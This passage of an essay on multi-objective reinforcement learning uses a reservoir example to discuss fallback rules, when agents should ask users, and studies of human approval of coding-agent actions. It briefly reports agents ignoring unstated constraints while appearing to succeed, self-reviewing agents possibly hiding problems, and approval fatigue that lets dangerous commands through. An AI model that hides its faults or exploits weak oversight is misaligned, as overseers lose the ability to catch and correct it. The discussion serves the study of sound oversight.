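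Their agent is a preference-conditioned network. It trains on each stored step under both the current weights and a past set, so that it adapts to the new weights without forgetting the old ones. A reservoir agent that has favoured water for years would have stored mostly seasons like A, and would have little to learn from once floods became the priority. Their method, diverse experience replay, therefore keeps a second store of complete episodes whose results differ widely.

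They tested it on Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights are the prices. Prices either jumped every 50,000 steps or drifted to a new random target over ten episodes. The table shows average regret per episode late in training. Regret is the best possible score under the current prices minus the agent's score.

| Method | Prices jump | Prices drift |
|---|---|---|
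| One network trained only on current prices | 0.275 | 0.258 |
| A separate network for each set of prices, with diverse replay | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network that takes prices as input, with diverse replay | 0.068 | 0.064 |

Separate networks did well when each had time to train, but failed when prices kept changing. The network that took prices as input did well in both cases. Diverse replay mattered mainly after sudden price changes, when regret without it was 0.184. When prices drifted, recent experience was already varied enough.

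Regret measures how far each episode's result falls short of the best result for that episode's weights. A reservoir agent with zero regret would still choose A at w = 0.7 and D at w = 0.4, and finish with (13, 10). Low regret is the right goal when prices really change, but it does not protect against a council that keeps changing its mind.

### Agents that respond to displeasure

Abels and colleagues give their agent the new weights, but people don't always say when their priorities change. The apologising agent from the previous section, in *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023), relies on signs of displeasure instead. A cleaning robot could use these signs to decide whether to finish cleaning or avoid disturbing someone. The agent's apology may include an acknowledgement, an explanation and an intention to improve. CSIRO's *AI Apology*, a doctoral project on the same idea,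 also aims to repair trust after a robot has caused harm.

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends this into a general framework but reports no experiments. The agent starts with a set of trained policies and a default based on what it knows about the user. After each interaction, it observes the user's face or voice, reviews its own behaviour, and may switch to another policy in the set. It doesn't learn new policies. It can store a profile for each user and use what it learns from all users to improve the default. Repeated displeasure from users may also reveal an objective that the designers left out.

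One rule they suggest for updating the weight on objective i is

Δᵢ = αᵢζ(observedᵢ − idealᵢ) − τᵢ,

where ζ is the user's reaction, αᵢ controls the size of the step, and τᵢ is a threshold meant to filter out weak signals. Suppose the agent is running B with equal weights, the ideal is (10, 9), α is 0.1 and τ is zero. A resident frowns, so ζ is −1. B is 2 points short of the ideal on water and 4 short on safety, so the weights rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.9. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give w = 0.4375, just below 4/9, and the agent switches to D.

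Switching policies after a single frown has lowered the town's water score by five points, and the agent couldn't tell from the frown what the resident was unhappy about. The rule gave safety the larger increase because B fell further short on it, but if the frown came from a farmer with dry fields, the switch made things worse. Harland and colleagues also describe a more cautious method, steering, which moves only to a neighbouring policy on the front. From B, the agent could move only to A or C. Steering makes errors smaller, but it responds slowly when someone wants a big change.

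Harland and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent corrects itself only after doing something unwelcome. They recommend that it make amends for any harm and explain each change, partly because an agent that reviews itself could hide its own problems. Another danger arises when several users share one outcome. If farmers complain after every dry season and residents after every wet one, an agent that always gives in might alternate between A and D. Over ten seasons, that adds up to (65, 50), while choosing B every season gives (80, 50).

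### Remedies and what they cost

The council could commit to one policy for several seasons. This prevents the harmful alternation between A and D and takes no extra computing. But the council then can't react to news, such as damage to a flood wall, and repeating one policy may not be the best plan. If the town judges a plan by the lower of its three-season totals, the best single policy is C, with 18, while using B for two seasons and then D gives 19.

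Remembering past rewards lets the agent respond to how things have turned out. Suppose the town follows B for two seasons, and calm weather brings a total of (16, 18) instead of the expected (16, 10). The lower of the two totals would now end at 19 if the town switched to D, and at 23 if it stayed with B. The agent also has to plan ahead. An operator who only maximises the lower running total each season picks C every time and finishes with a lower total of 18.

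An agent that remembers past rewards and acts on them also has to keep measuring rewards after training, which an ordinary agent does not, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. This is easy for a town that already records its water levels and floods, but harder for a robot whose training relied on thermal cameras and motion sensors that its eventual workplace lacks.

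An agent that can't observe its rewards could use a model to predict them, but the predictions can leave out information it needs. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, utility is the lower of two totals. The agent's first action earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and it can then add either (4, 0) or (0, 4). If it can see the first reward, it always finishes with (4, 4), a utility of 4. A model predicts the average, (2, 2), in both cases, so the agent chooses correctly only half the time and its utility averages 2. If another first action guarantees final totals of (3, 3), an agent without reward sensors should take it. Engineers who know that the sensors will be missing should therefore use the predicted rewards during training too. An agent that maximises the utility of its average totals needs to remember only expected rewards, which a model can supply.

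The most complete remedy is to let the council choose among plans that already include later switches. For three seasons, 12 of the 20 combinations are undominated, few enough to read through. But if each season can be wet or dry and the plan can respond to that, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 plans before dominated ones are removed. A plan such as B, B, D also depends on the council switching to D in the third season. If an election has changed the council's members by then, the new council can still compare the totals each policy would produce when added to the results of the first two seasons.

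## When an agent must act before anyone can choose

A council choosing a policy for next season can take a few weeks to decide, but an operator at the gates at two in the morning, with a storm due at five, can't call a meeting. If she keeps the gates shut until somebody answers the phone, the lake rises in the meantime, so waiting is one of her options and possibly the worst.

A coverage set helps only if someone has computed it and someone is free to choose from it before the agent has to act. For deployed agents, one or both of these conditions often do not hold.

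### Where postponement breaks down

The storm leaves too little time to choose from a coverage set, but other tasks have no such set because nobody has listed their objectives or trained policies for them. Many agents are now language models that search files, run code and send messages to carry out a written request, such as tidying up a company's customer records by Friday. Halfway through that task, the agent may find that the quick way to merge duplicate records loses some old addresses. Speed and completeness become competing objectives only at that point.

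Even a carefully prepared set can miss a trade-off. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a city whose traffic-control agent treats pollution as one objective. After a map of the results shows high pollution around a school, the city wants two objectives, one for overall pollution and one for pollution at sensitive places such as schools. The set it computed may not contain the policy it now wants.

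Long tasks also contain too many choices for a person to make each one. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exact length is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way.

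Suppose a 40-hour job involves one choice an hour between two acceptable ways to continue. There are then 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to do the job. Discarding the dominated ones might remove most of them, but too many would remain for anyone to read. The agent could instead stop and ask at each choice, but if every answer takes 20 minutes, 40 answers take more than 13 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that task lengths like this measure how long a person would need, which may be far longer than the model runs. Waiting for answers could therefore take up most of the job.

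### Every fallback is a completion

An agent that must act without an answer needs a fallback rule. The table shows what five common rules pick from the reservoir policies. The last column shows what they pick if the engineer reports flood safety on a scale with twice as many points, so that A, B, C, D and E score 2, 10, 12, 18 and 10.

| Rule | Pick | Pick with flood scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
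| Equal weights | B | D |
| Best worst score | C | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | B or C | C |
| Flood safety of at least 8 | D | D, if the limit doubles too |
| Keep the current policy | Whatever is running | Whatever is running |

The policy that equal weights favor depends on the units of measurement, so equal weights aren't neutral. On the original scale, they give B 6.5, C and D 6 each, and A 5.5. Doubling the flood scores raises D to 10.5 and B to only 9, though nothing about the lake has changed. The doubling has the same effect as lowering w from 1/2 to 1/3.

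The second rule is right for the town from earlier sections, because that is how the town judges its policies. Applying it for anyone else means assuming that six points of water and six points of safety are worth the same. On the doubled scale, B's lower score is 8 and C's is still 6.

If the utility function is a weighted sum, a policy's regret is always largest at w = 1 or w = 0. At w = 1, B falls 2 points short of A and C falls 4 short. At w = 0, B falls 4 points short of D and C falls 3 short. Both therefore have a maximum regret of 4, compared with 6 for E, 7 for D and 8 for A. The rule gives extreme weights full influence, however unlikely they are. Its result also depends on policies the agent won't use. If a broken gate rules out A, the best score at w = 1 drops to 8 and C's maximum regret falls to 3, which is then the lowest of any policy.

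Setting a minimum for flood safety amounts to choosing the policy, though a minimum seems more principled because it protects something people care about. A minimum of 8 leaves only D, which supplies 3 points of water. If the agent takes the policy with the most water among those that meet the minimum, a minimum of 6 gives C, 5 gives B and 1 gives A.

Keeping the current policy is a decision, though it is easy to mistake for not deciding because it requires no scores. It favours whoever happens to benefit from that policy. If the current policy is E, the agent keeps a policy that everyone agreed to discard.

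Some researchers let the objectives bargain or vote as if they were people. Hayes and colleagues reject this because the result comes with no guarantee about the user's utility. They add that the outcome of such bargaining, a Nash equilibrium, can even be Pareto-dominated. A vote also can't reflect that a person may care far more about one objective than another. A points vote on the reservoir policies shows how arbitrary the outcome can be. Water supply and flood safety each rank the policies, and a policy earns one point for every policy below it and half a point for a tie. With only A, B, C and D to rank, all four get 3 points. When E is added, C wins with 5 points to B's 4.5, although both objectives rank E below C.

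The first three rules in the table rank every pair of policies, counting ties as a ranking, so each is a completion. A minimum is also a completion if it comes with one rule for choosing among the policies that meet it and another for those that don't. Keeping the current policy determines only which policy ranks first, but an agent that always follows this rule behaves as if it ranked the current policy above every alternative. Drawing lots treats the options as equal. It is wasteful if people judge by averages, because an even draw between A, B, C and D averages (6.75, 5.25), while following B nine times out of ten and D otherwise averages (7.5, 5.4), which is better on both objectives.

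A council that picks B once may never have ranked the other policies. An agent with a fallback rule, however, will apply the same rule to later choices too. Its designers can't avoid giving it such a rule, but they can show the council a table like the one above before building in the rule.

### When asking is worth the delay

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* states a sensible condition for asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its later actions. Decision theory turns the second half of this condition into a number:

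value of asking = E[max u(π, w)] − max E[u(π, w)],

where u(π, w) is the score of policy π at weight w, each maximum is over the policies, and E averages over the weights the agent thinks possible. The first term is what the agent expects if it learns w and then picks a policy. The second is what it expects if it picks one now.

Suppose the operator thinks that w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2.

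| Policy | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 2.8 | 5.95 |
| B | 7.7 | 5.6 | 6.65 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| D | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.70 |

If she acts at once, her best choice is B, with an average of 6.65. If she asks first, she will run A when the answer is 0.9 and D when it is 0.2, for an average of 8.45. Asking first is better if the delay lowers that average by less than 1.8 points.

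A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the operator does. If w is either 0.5 or 0.6, B is best in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing. A less reliable answer is also worth less. If the council misstates its weight one time in five, the operator still does best to follow the answer, but her average drops to 7.4 and the question is worth only 0.75. If the council says yes to whatever she proposes, she learns nothing about w from its reply, and the question is worth nothing.

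Besides delay, the drawbacks of asking that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *LHAW* include the effort of switching attention and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. They measure how much the agent gains from asking and how many questions it asks, but leave putting both on one scale to later work. Someone must therefore settle another trade-off before the agent can use the formula, by deciding how many points of flood safety an hour of a council member's night is worth.

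### What happens when agents ask

Pu and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested whether asking helps in practice. They took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and gave the agents a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often each model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Task | Trials with a question | Success without asking | Success when able to ask |
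|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Using software tools | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Using software tools | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Using software tools | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Repairing code | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repairing code | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Repairing code | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Asking questions produced a clear gain for most of the models that did it often. Opus 4.5 solved all the tool tasks when it had full instructions. Without them it lost 53 points, and asking questions recovered 31 of those. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only one in nine repair trials and gained nothing, although GPT-5.2's result shows that useful answers were available. These models date from the second half of 2025, and current ones may ask at different rates.

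Telling the agent how busy the user is changes how often it asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials, and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When they said that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. This reduced the interruptions by more than half and the benefit by about a third, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the executive.

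An agent can't ask about missing information it doesn't notice. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail seemed to make the gap easier to notice. An instruction to keep the lake at "a reasonable level" is vague in the same way.

It also matters whether the goal or the constraints are unclear. In *AM-Bench* (2026), unclear goals mostly kept agents from finishing, and some runs stopped to ask for information and never completed the task. Unclear constraints made agents less compliant with the rules. For a trade-off such as water against flood safety, weaker compliance is more worrying because it is harder to notice than an unfinished task. An agent that fills the lake and ignores an unstated safety limit appears to have succeeded.

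*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions put to users grew, while the burden on users kept rising. To be useful, a question must concern something that affects the result, and the user must be able to answer it.

### Asking too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, varied the timing. They ran agents on 84 tasks with missing information and supplied the answer at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. Their model of the result is

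V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of the answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. Since the agent can't undo those actions, the answer can improve only the rest.

On short tool-use tasks, learning a missing goal helped most near the start. Agents that never learned the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks, while those that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78%, nearly as many as with full instructions. The rate was 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and by 70% learning it made no difference. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

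The paper's own results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The figures for tool use also come from only 18 combinations of model and task. A safer conclusion is that delay usually reduces success, by an amount that varies a lot between tasks.

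When the agents decided for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Sonnet halfway through. Yet Sonnet completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking earlier and more often was not associated with better results in this test. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

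In all of these tests, the simulated user knows the correct answer. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid interpretations. A council that can't rank B against D has no such answer to give, so the gains could be smaller for real value trade-offs.

Evidence from actual use is closer to the reservoir problem. Anthropic used its Claude model to classify 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This resembles the decision support scenario on a small scale, since users see real alternatives during the work. But we can't tell from the data whether the agent stopped at the right moments or left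 out an option that the user would have preferred.

### Approval without reading

Another approach is to have a person approve each action the agent proposes, which appears to leave every decision with people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

That number alone is weak evidence, because most requests are probably harmless. In a more informative controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that removes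 most of these requests. Still, the software developer Simon Willison independently agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe.

In terms of the reservoir calculation, someone who approves nearly everything gives nearly the same reply at w = 0.9 as at w = 0.2. The operator accepts the delay but learns almost nothing from the reply. Worse, the record shows that a person approved the decision, although the agent made it.

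People look harder at some proposals than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This may simply be because plans are wrong more often than commands, but it is consistent with the argument for coverage sets that people judge better when they can see the whole course of action.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. They seem to move from approving steps to watching the work. This saves time if the user can spot a bad trade-off while the agent can still reverse it.

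### Choosing in advance for kinds of situation

Before the season, the council could look at the four policies and choose A for the operator to run in dry years and D in wet ones. If w is 0.9 in dry years and 0.2 in wet ones, and both kinds are equally common, an operator who knows which kind of year it is gets the full 8.45 without calling anyone. With a forecast that is right four times out of five, she averages 7.4, which is still better than running B every year.

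This solves the problem of time. It also requires fewer decisions, one for each kind of weather instead of one for each night. The council still completes the ranking early, but it does so separately for each kind of weather and after seeing the actual policies, so it knows far more than an engineer who sets w before training.

The situations still have to be defined, and people tend to define them too broadly. Claude Code lets users write standing rules about which commands need no approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every such command and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing. Such rules end the requests for approval without separating the commands that need it from those that don't.

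Narrow rules can conflict. If heavy rain is forecast during a drought, the council's instructions point to both A and D. The council can say in advance which rule takes priority, but only if it foresees the trade-off.

### Buying time with a holding action

Sometimes the agent can do something useful now that leaves the main choice open. In the two-decision season, holding water in spring keeps A, B and C available, while releasing it leaves only D and E. Suppose the council can't meet before spring but can answer at no cost before summer.

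| Plan | Result at w = 0.9 | Result at w = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before spring | A, 9.1 | D, 7.8 | 8.45 |
| Hold water, ask before summer | A, 9.1 | C, 6.0 | 7.55 |
| Run B without asking | B, 7.7 | B, 5.6 | 6.65 |
| Release water, ask before summer | E, 4.1 | D, 7.8 | 5.95 |

Holding the water and asking later gains 0.9 points, half of the 1.8 that asking first would gain. It is the better plan whenever waiting for an answer in spring would lose more than 0.9 points. Releasing the water first is worse than never asking, so the value of asking later depends heavily on what the agent does in the meantime.

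Holding water also favors some preferences over others. A council with w = 0.9 loses nothing, because A is still available, but a council with w = 0.2 loses 1.8 points, because it wanted D, which is no longer available. If the first weight belongs to the farmers and the second to the riverside residents, only the residents lose from the delay. A designer should therefore consider whose options a holding action closes, as well as how many it leaves open.

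Holding actions work best when few steps are irreversible. Anthropic had Claude judge a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, and Claude rated 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that stops only before irreversible actions would stop about eight times in 1,000 actions. However, Claude judged each action without seeing the whole job, and a series of reversible steps can still take so long that another choice is no longer possible. People may also not examine those eight requests closely, since even early on the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. The agent would do better to present the alternatives and their results than to ask only for approval.

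During the storm, the agent may have no action that postpones the trade-off, because shutting the gates endangers the houses above the dam and opening them endangers the houses below.

### Predicting the answer and switching at once

An agent that has worked with the same people for years may be able to guess what they would say. Suppose the operator's records make her 90% sure that w is 0.9. Her expected score is 8.47 if she runs A at once and 8.97 if she asks first, so a question is now worth only 0.5. An agent with a good model of the user can therefore ask fewer questions, which helps when there are too many choices. But there is a 10% chance that w is really 0.2, in which case A scores 2.8 and D would have scored 7.8.

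Harland and colleagues build such a model from users' reactions, and the agent uses it to choose a policy from its stored set. They concede that the agent remains "one step behind", because its current policy reflects the circumstances of the previous interaction. After three dry years, the agent would have learned to favour water just as the first storm arrived. They also argue that no system, however intelligent, can be certain of a person's preferences before meeting them, so some correction afterwards is unavoidable. They recommend combining their method with prediction so that the method is needed less often.

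Stored policies remove the wait for retraining. An agent that already has policies A, B, C and D, or a preference-conditioned policy, can change its behavior as soon as someone gives it a new w. This helps when retraining is slow and people can choose quickly, but not when the agent is waiting for people to choose.

Carrying out a change of policy may also take longer than selecting one. Hayes and colleagues describe governments that plan military purchases, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build. A new government can select another plan from a precomputed set in a minute, but cancelling orders brings penalties and retraining costs, and can leave the forces unbalanced for a time. As with a mid-season change at the reservoir, the agent has to plan from its current state, and some policies in the original set are no longer available.

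All of these replies can fail when a trade-off is unforeseen. Suppose the operator learns on the night of the storm that fish are spawning below the dam. The two-objective set has no policy that accounts for them, the council's standing instructions don't cover them, and nothing in her records shows how much the council cares about them. If opening the gates slightly would give her another hour, she can use it to phone someone. Otherwise, she has to weigh the fish against the houses herself, and the council can only review her decision afterwards and add fish habitat to its objectives.
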